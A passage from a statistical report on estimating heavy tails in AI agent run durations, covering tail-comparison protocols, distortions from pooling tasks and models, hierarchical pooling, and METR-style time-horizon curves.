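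A correlation from one study may not suit another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates the correlation between runs of the same agent configuration on one task, to see how well scores separate the configurations. For this purpose, a higher correlation means fewer runs are needed. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 (the share of variance in the averages that reflects real differences) takes an average of four runs at ρ = 0.5 and 16 at ρ = 0.2. According to the paper, mixing the raw scores of several tasks would inflate the correlation, because differences between tasks would count as differences between configurations.

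### Zhou's protocol for comparing tails

Comparing two tails takes more data than describing one. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether ξ reveals differences between language models that simpler measures miss. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings. The Detoxify classifier scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Estimating the tail of these scores raises the same statistical problems as estimating the tail of agents' run durations.

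The protocol has five requirements, or gates, that a pair of models must pass before a difference in ξ counts.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Similar means | The 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies within ±0.10 |
| 2. Similar tail size | The 95% interval for the difference in the mean of the worst tenth lies within ±0.20 |
| 3. Sample size | Both models have enough exceedances, by default at least 500 |
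| 4. Fit | A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalised Pareto for either model |
| 5. Stability | Moving the threshold by two percentage points changes each ξ by less than 0.05 |

A pair that passes all five gates must also have estimates of ξ that differ by more than 0.10, with 95% intervals that don't overlap. Gates 1 and 2 require positive evidence of similarity, because a small sample can fail to show a difference that exists. These two gates matter only when the question is whether ξ adds anything to simpler measures.

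The sample-size formula starts from the standard error of ξ. For two models with m exceedances each, the difference has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/m). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δξ at the 5% significance level, that difference must be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

m ≥ 15.7(1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)².

When ξ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts if the tail is the top 5%. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 125,600 prompts per model. Zhou's 30,000 prompts yield 1,500 exceedances, slightly fewer than needed to detect a difference of 0.10.

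For a heavier tail with ξ = 0.67 (α = 1.5), the requirement rises to about 4,360 exceedances, or 87,000 runs per agent. An analyst willing to assume a power law could use the Hill estimator, which needs about 700 exceedances.

The full protocol is stricter than the test behind the formula. Zhou simulated pairs with known values of ξ and applied the two final criteria. Pairs with no difference passed at most 4% of the time. With 1,500 exceedances, pairs with a true difference of 0.15 passed 90% of the time. Pairs with a true difference of 0.10 passed about 46% of the time even in large samples, because about half of the estimated differences fall below the required 0.10. Zhou recommends planning for differences about one and a half times the smallest one worth reporting.

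The gates stopped three false results. The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, in which Zhou added random noise to one model's internal representation of its input. The estimate of ξ rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed the goodness-of-fit test. But each condition had only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

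The second problem was a false heavy tail. Estimates of ξ for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, even though a score that cannot exceed 1 cannot have a heavy tail. Three of the models failed the fit test. With a higher threshold, one model's estimate dropped to −1.01 because many of its highest scores were just below 1. Zhou replaced each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the new scores passed the fit test for all four models, and the estimates ranged from −0.18 to 0.

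Zhou describes these near-zero values as the true tail shape, but ξ depends on the scale. For small scores, the new scale is almost the logarithm of the old one, and a logarithm turns any power law into an exponential tail, with ξ = 0. Changing the scale removes the ceiling but would also hide any power law below it, so analysts should not rescale durations this way. When runs pile up at a time limit, treating them as censored solves the same problem and keeps the original scale.

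The third false result came from trying several thresholds. On the new scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. One pair passed the first four gates and both final criteria, but only at the 97th percentile, where the difference was 0.139. That result would have been publishable if reported alone, but it failed the stability gate because one model's estimate changed too much at neighbouring thresholds.

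However, the stability gate may be too strict. Only 300 exceedances remain at the 99th percentile, so estimates of ξ at that threshold and at the 97th percentile often differ by more than 0.05 by chance alone. By the standard error formula, a pair with perfectly stable tails would fail the gate about half the time. Zhou acknowledges that the tolerance has no theoretical basis.

No pair passed the whole protocol, but this is weak evidence that the tails are alike. Only one pair was similar enough in mean and tail size to test the question, and its two ξ estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. Zhou also chose the 99th percentile for the final comparison after seeing the data, which left 300 exceedances, fewer than the protocol's default minimum of 500. With 300, the true difference in ξ would have to be about 0.2 to have an 80% chance of being detected. A second score for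 the same texts, based on their improbability under another language model, failed the fit gate for every model.

The study covers one set of prompts and four fairly small models, and on real data the protocol has only rejected claims. Zhou's simulations show that the final criteria can detect a true difference, but the simulations don't test the gates for similarity, fit or stability. The sample-size formula applies directly to agents' durations, with the effective number of exceedances replacing m when tasks repeat. Researchers would have to reset the tolerances before looking at the data, based on how large a difference in ξ would change a decision.

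## How pooling tasks, runs and models distorts the tail of durations

The formulas so far treat every run above the threshold as a draw from one distribution. A real log mixes tasks of different sizes, several models and many users, each with its own distribution of durations. Fitting a single tail to all of them can cause opposite errors, because the pooled runs may follow a power law that no single task follows, or may hide a heavy tail that belongs to a small share of the runs.

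### How pooling can invent a power law

Suppose each task's durations are exponential, with a constant hazard h that differs between tasks. The share of one task's runs that last longer than t is e^(−ht), so the pooled survival function is the average of e^(−ht) across tasks. Suppose also that the hazards follow a gamma distribution, which has the density b^a·h^(a−1)·e^(−bh)/Γ(a), where a and b are positive constants and Γ is the gamma function. The average is then

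S(t) = (b^a/Γ(a)) · ∫ h^(a−1)·e^(−(b+t)h) dh = (b/(b + t))^a = (1 + t/b)^(−a).

The second step uses the fact that the integral of h^(a−1)·e^(−ch) over all positive h is Γ(a)/c^a. Once t is much longer than b, the pooled curve is a power law with tail exponent a, even though every task has an exponential tail.

*The heterogeneity of inter-contact time distributions* gives this result for the gaps between meetings of pairs of mobile devices. It adds that, when every pair's gaps are exponential, the gamma is the only distribution of hazards that produces exactly this curve. In its data, the pairs with exponential gaps had hazards close to a gamma distribution, so their pooled gaps followed a power law.

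With a = 1.5 and b = 5 minutes, the average run lasts ten minutes and one run in 125 lasts more than two hours. If every task had the same hazard and the average were still ten minutes, only about six runs in a million would last that long. The pooled hazard is a/(b + t), which falls from 0.3 per minute at the start to 0.012 per minute after two hours. It falls because the runs still going come increasingly from the slow tasks, even though each task's hazard stays constant.

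An operator can still use the pooled curve to estimate how many of next week's runs will last more than two hours, provided the mix of tasks stays the same. But the curve can be badly wrong about a particular run. According to the pooled curve, a run that has lasted two hours has an average of 250 minutes left. If the operator knows that this task takes ten minutes on average, the expected remaining time is ten minutes, however long the run has already lasted.

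The difference also affects whether to restart an old run. If the hazard falls with age within a single task, a fresh attempt may finish sooner than the old one. If each task's hazard is constant and the pooled hazard falls only because of the mix of tasks, restarting gains nothing, because a fresh attempt has the same expected remaining time as the old one.

### The same effect in the length of model outputs

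The pooled tail depends only on how common very low hazards are, so the hazards don't have to follow a gamma distribution. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* proves this for the length of a language model's answers, assuming that each answer has its own fixed chance p of ending at each token and that the density of p across answers is close to c·p^(α−1) when p is small.

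An answer with ending chance p is longer than n tokens with probability (1 − p)^n, so the share of all answers longer than n is the integral of (1 − p)^n·f(p). Answers whose p is above some fixed value δ contribute at most (1 − δ)^n, which falls exponentially and soon becomes negligible. For the other answers, the proof substitutes p = u/n. As n grows, (1 − u/n)^n approaches e^(−u), while f(u/n) is close to c·(u/n)^(α−1) and dp becomes du/n. Collecting the powers of n leaves n^(−α) times the integral of c·u^(α−1)·e^(−u), which is c·Γ(α). The share of answers longer than n is therefore about

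c·Γ(α)/n^α.

If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, for example, α is 1 and the exact share is 1/(n + 1), so the mean is infinite. But if p never falls below some minimum, the tail eventually becomes exponential. With a minimum of one in 10,000, the power law could hold up to roughly 10,000 tokens but not far beyond.

This proof mixes answers to the same prompt, so holding the task fixed doesn't necessarily remove a mixture. The weak point is the assumption about very small values of p, which the paper motivates with examples but doesn't measure. One example, that a model writing structured data between two braces is very unlikely to stop before the closing brace, also fits poorly. The chance of stopping there changes during an answer, but the proof needs it to stay fixed within each answer and differ between answers.

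The paper's measurements suggest that tails are heavier when the model has more freedom over the length of its answer. If lengths were exponentially distributed, the 99th percentile would be 6.6 times the median. The ratio averaged 6.9 for prompts that asked for code or structured output, 11.9 for factual questions, 13.0 for creative writing and 16.5 for conversation and role-play. Each prompt had only 100 answers, so its 99th percentile depends on the one or two longest.

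### Checking whether a power law comes from pooling

A good fit to the pooled data doesn't show where the power law comes from. Okada, Yamanishi and Masuda (2019), in *Long-tailed distributions of inter-event times as mixtures of exponential distributions*, found that mixtures of a few exponentials fitted the gaps between people's actions in several data sets about as well as leading methods for fitting power laws. The two models can still give very different probabilities for rarer, longer gaps, because a mixture of a few exponentials always ends in an exponential tail, set by its slowest component.

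Comparing the pooled data with the separate groups is more informative, but the samples have to be the same size, because a power law is easier to reject in a larger sample. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) uses data on 1,537 people with at least 300 recorded movements each, and compares the longest 20% of each person's movements with a pooled sample of the same size. The test rejected a power law for 52.9% of the individual tails but only 16.7% of the pooled ones. The power law also covered about three times as large a share of the data in the pooled samples as in the individual ones.

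The same comparison would work for agents if some tasks have hundreds of repeated runs. If pooled samples look more like a power law than single-task samples of the same size, differences between tasks are probably producing at least part of that resemblance. This wouldn't prove that individual tasks have thin tails. Nearly half of the individual tails in the mobility study passed the test, and a tail of 60 movements is too small to rule out much.

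### How pooling can hide a heavy tail

Now suppose that tasks really do have power-law tails, but with different exponents. In 99% of runs α is 3, and in the other 1% it is 1.2, with the same minimum duration u. The pooled survival function is

S(t) = 0.99·(t/u)^(−3) + 0.01·(t/u)^(−1.2).

The two terms are equal when (t/u)^1.8 = 99, at about 13 times the minimum duration. Most surviving runs come from the common class before that point and from the rare class after it. Fewer than one run in 1,000 lasts that long, so a sample of 1,000 will typically contain one such run or none.

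| Duration, as a multiple of the minimum | Runs that last longer | Prediction with α = 3 | Share of these runs from the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 107 | 1 in 125 | 15% |
| 13 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 2,200 | 51% |
| 30 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 27,000 | 82% |
| 100 | 1 in 24,500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% |

The Hill estimator applied to all 1,000 runs would give an α of about 2.96 with a standard error of 0.09, which would appear to confirm precisely that α is 3. An analyst who used 3 would underestimate the number of runs longer than 100 times the minimum (five hours, if the minimum is three minutes) by a factor of about 40.

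If the runs were labelled by class, the same data would usually be enough to detect the problem. About ten of the 1,000 runs belong to the rare class. A fit to those ten alone would have a wide 95% interval, but the interval would exclude 3 about 85% of the time.

At long enough durations, the group with the smallest exponent determines the pooled tail, whatever its share of the data. *Quantifying invariant features of within-group inequality in consumption across groups* (2016) gives a similar rule for the sum of two quantities with power-law tails: the heavier tail dominates. But this may happen only at durations far longer than any in the data. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) pooled samples whose exponents fluctuated around a common value, and the pooled data had roughly that exponent.

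The further an analyst extrapolates, the less variation between tasks' exponents is tolerable. If the exponents follow a normal distribution with mean ᾱ and standard deviation s, the pooled curve on logarithmic axes falls with a slope of ᾱ − s²·ln(t/u) at duration t, where u is the threshold. This slope is the pooled exponent. With a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 1.45 at 100 times the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 1.09, close to the value of 1 at which the mean duration becomes infinite.

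*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found a spread that wide when it fitted the time between conflicts separately for each pair of opponents. The density exponents ranged from about 1 to 2, so α ranged from about 0 to 1. Such small values are possible because the fit has an upper limit. A power law was much more plausible than an exponential for every pair, so pooling didn't create the power law in this data, but a single exponent could still be a poor summary of all the pairs.

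### Differences between tasks

Task difficulty can reverse the apparent relationship between how long an agent works and whether it succeeds. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared the number of steps in successful and failed runs. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Almost every agent attempted every task once.

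The first comparison pooled the tasks of each agent separately. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. The second comparison looked at different agents on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%).

The reversal occurs because every agent took more steps on harder tasks, and agents also fail more often on those. An example with invented numbers shows how. On an easy task, an agent succeeds 90% of the time, taking 22 steps when it succeeds and 20 when it fails. On a hard task, it succeeds 20% of the time, taking 66 steps when it succeeds and 60 when it fails. Successes take 10% more steps than failures on both tasks. But if the agent attempts both equally often, its successes average 30 steps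 and its failures about 56, because most of the failures come from the hard task.

Holding the task fixed creates a different problem, because the successful and failed runs then come from different agents. A persistent agent may take more steps on every task and also solve more of them. Mehtiyev and Assunção point out this limitation. They had only one run per agent and task, so they couldn't hold both fixed.

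Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each task and ranked the four runs by token cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. For a given agent and task, then, a longer run does not seem to be a strong sign of either success or failure.

These comparisons concern averages or ranks, so they don't estimate α. But they matter for interpreting the longest runs in a log, which come disproportionately from hard tasks. Even if most of the longest 1% of runs failed, stopping runs at that length could lose substantial useful work, because successful runs on a hard task may be as long as failed ones.

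### Differences between runs of the same task

Repeated runs of one task also differ, though by less than the pooled data might suggest. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, had Claude Code attempt 33 tasks, each in a cleaner and a messier version of the same code, with ten runs per version. In a typical group of ten runs, the highest input token count was about 2.5 times the lowest, and the ratio was above 2 in roughly 72% of groups. For the most extreme task, the ratio was between seven and eight in both versions. Input tokens ranged from 1.4 to 10.6 million on the cleaner code and from 1.8 to 14.3 million on the messier code.

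A ratio of 2.5 between the largest and smallest token use is small for ten runs. If token use were exponentially distributed, the largest of ten values would typically be around 40 times the smallest. For a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the largest and smallest of ten values differ by 3.08σ on average, so a ratio of 2.5 implies a σ of about 0.3. The average ratio of about 2 that Bai and colleagues found among four runs implies a σ of about 0.34.

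The lognormal that matches Anthropic's two percentiles for Claude Code has a σ of 1.32. If repeated runs of each request varied with a σ of 0.3, that variation would account for only about 5% of the variance in the logarithm of duration, and the rest would come from differences between requests, users and models. The comparison is rough because it sets input tokens on benchmark tasks against clock time in everyday use, but it suggests that much of the heavy tail in everyday use comes from what people ask for.

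However, ten runs per task provide little information about rare events. A fault that makes one run in 100 loop for hours would appear in fewer than 10% of ten-run samples. Variation also differs between tasks, since one task produced both of those extreme ranges.

Data cleaning can remove the tail within tasks. Before calculating averages, Trivedi and Schmitt dropped every run more than 50% away from its group's median, or 9.7% of runs. A lognormal with a σ of 0.3 would put about 10% of runs outside that range, so most of the dropped runs were probably ordinary variation. The filter makes sense for comparing typical token use, which was the study's purpose. But it excludes any run longer than 1.5 times its group's median, so the remaining data can't reveal a heavy tail within a task.

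### Differences between models and versions

Agents can differ greatly in run length on the same tasks. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared several agents on the same 110 tasks. In the same general-purpose harness, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per run and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6, although the two models used different reasoning-effort settings. Changing the effort setting alone, from lowest to highest, raised Claude Opus 4.8's average in Claude Code from 31.3 actions to 54.4.

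Newer versions don't consistently run longer or shorter. Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 averaged 47.2, 42.8, 33.2 and 47.6 actions. A log that spans a release therefore mixes two distributions, and it is hard to guess in advance whether the newer version's runs will be longer or shorter.

Badertdinov and Golubev checked whether such differences were just variation between runs by repeatedly splitting an agent's runs of each task into two halves and comparing the halves. The number of actions appeared to differ in 6.3% of these splits, close to the 5% expected with a 95% interval. An analyst could check tails the same way. If α differs as much between two halves of one model's runs as it does between two models, the data don't show a difference between the models.

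The gap between models can widen on the tasks that produce the longest runs. Bai and colleagues compared token use on 230 tasks that all eight of their models solved and 100 tasks that all eight failed. GPT-5 used less than 0.5 million more tokens on the failed tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. A comparison on solved tasks alone would miss most of that difference.

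Averaging tail estimates across models is especially misleading. Suppose ten models each handle a tenth of the runs, with a minimum duration of one minute. Nine have an α of 2 and one has an α of 1.2, so the average α is 1.92. The next table shows the duration that one run in 10,000 exceeds.

| Basis of the estimate | Duration that 1 run in 10,000 exceeds |
|---|---|
| Each of the nine models with α = 2 | 1.7 hours |
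| The average α, 1.92 | 2.0 hours |
| The true pooled distribution | 5.6 hours |
| The model with α = 1.2 | 36 hours |

The average exponent gives a figure that is close to that of the nine ordinary models, but almost three times too low for the service as a whole and 18 times too low for the model that most needs attention.

### Changes in who uses the agent

When the mix of users changes, the median turn duration can stay steady while the top of the distribution shifts. Anthropic expects this pattern in a fast-growing product because new users are less experienced and less likely to let the agent work freely. Their short turns can offset established users' longer turns at the median, but the 99.9th percentile depends mostly on people who give the agent long tasks.

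New users can also lower the top percentiles without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose experienced users produce all the turns above 45 minutes, and these make up 0.1% of the total. If newcomers double the number of turns but add no long ones, the share above 45 minutes falls to 0.05%. If α is 1.5, the 99.9th percentile drops by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6, from 45 minutes to 28. The number of long turns, and therefore the amount of supervision they need, stays the same. Reporting the number of turns above a fixed duration alongside the percentile would show this.

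### Fitting each class separately

The most direct remedy is to divide the runs into classes, such as types of task or versions of a model, and fit a separate tail to each. If w_j is the share of runs in class j and S_j(t) is that class's survival function, the pooled survival function is the sum of w_j·S_j(t). Unlike a single fit to the pooled data, this sum allows for the crossover between light-tailed and heavy-tailed classes. If the mix of tasks or users changes, the analyst can also update the shares without estimating the tails again.

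Sorting tasks into classes works only if the classes capture the differences that matter. Human estimates of difficulty may not be enough. Bai and colleagues found only a modest association between token use and experts' estimates of how long a task takes a person (a rank correlation of 0.32). Of the tasks that experts thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they put at over an hour. Classes based on such estimates would still mix short and long work. Classes based on an agent's own earlier runs of similar tasks may separate the two better.

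Fitting each class separately gives less precise estimates from the same number of runs, because every class needs its own long runs. Estimating α to within 20% takes about 96 independent exceedances, so ten classes need about 960, and more if many of the runs repeat the same tasks.

### Rescaling by each task's median

When each task has too few runs for its own fit, the analyst can divide every duration by the median for its task and pool the results. This assumes that the tasks' distributions differ in scale but share the same shape. In the gamma example, the rescaled durations would all follow one exponential, and the power law would disappear. If each task has a power-law tail with the same α, dividing by a constant leaves α unchanged. Comparing the pooled tail before and after rescaling therefore helps show whether a heavy tail comes from differences between tasks or from variation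 within them.

Dividing durations by their task's median can itself create a heavy tail, because a median from a few runs is noisy. Suppose durations are exponential and each task has five runs. The median falls below a small cut-off only if at least three of the runs do, which has a probability roughly proportional to the cube of the cut-off. The ratios of durations to medians therefore have a power-law tail with α = 3. With three runs per task, α would be 2. The problem is milder when very short runs are rare, as they seem to be on coding benchmarks. The analyst can measure it by simulating thin-tailed durations with the same number of runs per task, rescaling them in the same way and checking how heavy the resulting tail is.

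Medians have an advantage when runs have a time limit, because a task's median can still be calculated if fewer than half of its runs reach the limit. But dividing durations by each task's median also rescales the limit, so it differs between tasks. A 60-minute limit becomes 30 times the median for a two-minute task and twice the median for a half-hour task. The fit should therefore treat each cut-off run as censored at its task's rescaled limit.

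The assumption that tasks share a common shape is doubtful if expensive tasks vary more from run to run, as they did in Bai and colleagues' data. The pooled tail would then be too heavy for short tasks and too light for the long ones that matter most. Splitting the tasks into a few groups by median duration and comparing the groups' rescaled tails would reveal this.

### Testing for equal exponents and sharing one estimate

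Classes can also share α but differ in scale, which is a weaker assumption because only their tails need to be alike. Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, show how to test and use this assumption. They use ξ = 1/α. Each class has its own threshold u_j, its own number of exceedances m_j and its own Hill estimate ξ_j.

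For independent classes, their test statistic is

Λ = Σ m_j·(ξ_j − ξ̄)²/ξ_j²,

where ξ̄ is the average of the ξ_j, weighted by m_j/ξ_j². If all classes have the same ξ, Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are classes.

Suppose three classes have 100 exceedances each and estimates of α of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, so the ξ_j are 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50. Then ξ̄ is 0.61 and Λ is 12.7. This is well above the 5% critical value of 5.99, so the test rejects a common α. With the same estimates but only 30 exceedances each, Λ would be 3.8 and the test would not reject. Passing the test with so few long runs is therefore weak evidence that the exponents are equal.

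The test also assumes that runs within a class are independent and that the thresholds are high enough to make the bias in each Hill estimate negligible. If a class contains many repeated runs of the same tasks, dividing its m_j by the design effect roughly corrects for their dependence.

If a common exponent is reasonable, the most precise combined estimate for independent classes weights each ξ_j by m_j. The estimate of a rare duration for class j then becomes

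t_p = u_j·(m_j/(n_j·p))^ξ,

with the shared ξ but the class's own threshold and counts. A class with 25 exceedances has a standard error of 20% for its own ξ. Sharing the estimate with three other classes of the same size reduces that to 10%. Daouia and colleagues also prove that, when the classes have identical distributions, the weighted estimate is as precise in large samples as a Hill estimate from the combined data. Companies that can't share their logs could therefore exchange just their estimates and counts.

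A stronger assumption is that the extreme durations themselves are nearly equal across classes. Daouia and colleagues provide a separate test for this. When the assumption holds, they take the geometric mean of the classes' estimates of t_p, because errors in extrapolated durations are multiplicative. Tasks of different sizes will rarely satisfy the assumption, but two weeks of the same workload might.

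### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model is a compromise between fitting one exponent α to all classes and fitting a separate α to each. It treats the classes' exponents as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve for ln α, and estimates that distribution's mean and standard deviation from the data. This moves each class's estimate towards the overall mean, and further when the class has fewer long runs.

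The standard error of ln α is about 1/√m for a class with m exceedances. If the true values of ln α vary between classes with standard deviation τ, the weight on the class's own estimate is

τ²/(τ² + 1/m).

With τ = 0.2, a class with 100 exceedances has a weight of 0.8 on its own estimate, and one with 25 has 0.5. If the smaller class's own estimate is 1.2 and the overall mean is 1.7, the model's estimate for that class would be about 1.43. Across many classes, such estimates are more accurate on average than separate ones.

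Pulling each class's α toward the overall mean can hide a class with a dangerously heavy tail, because the model assumes that the classes are similar enough to be informative about one another. The rare class in the crossover example has ten exceedances and an estimated α of 1.2, while the overall mean α is 3. With τ = 0.2, the model would raise the class's α to about 2.3 and understate the share of its runs that last more than 100 times the minimum by a factor of about 165.

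Estimating τ from the data helps only if several classes differ in this way, because one exception among many has little effect on the estimate. A shared distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution would pull extreme classes less strongly towards the mean. When there is already a reason to treat a class differently, for example because it involves a new AI model or an agent that works without a user present, it is safer to estimate that class separately.

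### Reporting the heaviest class

For decisions about the worst cases, the analyst can estimate only the class with the heaviest tail and report its α and its share of all runs. At long enough durations, this class accounts for nearly all the runs. In the crossover example, the rare class accounts for 98% of runs longer than 100 times the minimum. At lower thresholds, the estimate omits most of the runs above the threshold, so it shouldn't replace an ordinary estimate of the 99th percentile.

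Choosing the smallest of many estimates of α exaggerates how heavy the tail is. If 20 classes all have an α of 1.5 and 25 exceedances each, the smallest estimate will typically be about 1.1 by chance. The analyst can avoid this by using half of the runs to identify the class with the heaviest tail and the other half to estimate its α. If tasks have repeated runs, all runs of a task should go in the same half, or one unusual task could influence both the choice and the estimate.

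## Estimating how failure rises with task length

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the shape of the decline determines its success rate on tasks far longer or shorter than those in a test. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the agent has not failed by time t, measured by how long the work would take a human.

### From attempts to a 50% horizon

The standard method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people between one second and 30 hours.

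A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes, the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120. A fourth person who gives up after four hours doesn't affect it. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, a threshold that represents human performance separates the two. The last step fits a curve to these outcomes:

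S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β).

H is the 50% time horizon, since S(H) = ½, and β is the slope (not the Weibull shape β used earlier for durations). The odds of success are (H/t)^β, so at β = 1, doubling the task length halves the odds. METR calls the curve logistic because the log-odds are linear in ln t. As a function of t itself, the curve is log-logistic.

Kwa and colleagues estimated H and β by maximum likelihood, separately for each agent. They weighted each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. For the confidence interval, they refitted the curve to 10,000 random samples, each made by drawing task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks.

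On the same curve, the horizon for any other success rate p is H·(1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Kwa and colleagues did not think they had enough data to measure a 95% horizon.

When t is much longer than H, S(t) is close to (t/H)^(−β), a power law with tail exponent β. Choosing a logistic curve therefore means assuming that success has a heavy tail. With β = 1, an agent would still complete about 1% of tasks 100 times as long as its horizon.

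### Current horizons

In the 2025 paper, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval 166 to 240 days). Both figures are now out of date. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. They add in the report's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

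The difficulty was already visible on the previous set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced that set of 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. But a few months later, the best models could do nearly all of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so far above the estimate because only 19 of the software tasks took people more than eight hours, which left little evidence of where the model would start to fail. Since May 2026, METR has labelled any horizon above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

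Errors in the horizon estimates for different models are highly correlated, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises all the estimates. The growth rate of horizons is therefore known more accurately than any single horizon.

### What can move the estimate

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven, mainly because the model did very well on five long research-engineering tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

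Failures on very easy tasks can raise the estimated 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as one where it predicts 50%. Easy failures therefore make the whole fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later when there are few long tasks to constrain it. Removing the easy failures raised the slope β from about 0.6 to about 1, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

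METR found an error of its own with a similar effect. Until March 2026, its fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' own estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, so a model that completes them looks better than it is. To estimate this bias, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 25% to 40% lower. But the extrapolation is unreliable, because adding as much noise as the data already contain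 sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

Leaving out failed human attempts creates an error in the other direction. In the 2025 paper, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Some of the people who failed would presumably have needed more time, so dropping them is much like dropping agent runs that reach a time limit. If the person who gave up after four hours in the earlier example is counted as needing at least that long, the geometric mean rises from 60 minutes to at least 85. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from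 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

### A constant hazard

All these estimates use the logistic curve, which METR borrowed from the statistics of educational testing. Ord proposed a simpler one in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a task consists of N subtasks of equal length, the agent completes each with probability q, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The agent then succeeds with probability q^N. Since N is proportional to the task's length, success falls exponentially:

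S(t) = 2^(−t/H).

The hazard is constant at (ln 2)/H per minute of human time, where H is the 50% horizon, which is also the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The subtasks can differ in length, as long as each is as likely to succeed as any set of smaller subtasks that take a person the same total time.

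Ord argued that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic did, with one parameter instead of two, but he did not formally compare the fits. The curve predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. If the curve is right, agents may fail because they seldom recover from their mistakes, since the curve describes tasks in which one failed step is enough to fail the whole task.

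Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, a gap of roughly six doublings. At the seven-month doubling time that Ord used, the 99% horizon would reach any given length nearly four years after the 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be about 22 months.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, and Ord takes this as a sign that progress lowers the hazard by the same factor at every task length. That inference requires a constant hazard. If the hazard falls with length, halving it at every length more than doubles the horizons.

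People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, it was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would put it near 0.4%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors, but also noted that combining data from people of different ability would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

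### A hazard that falls with length

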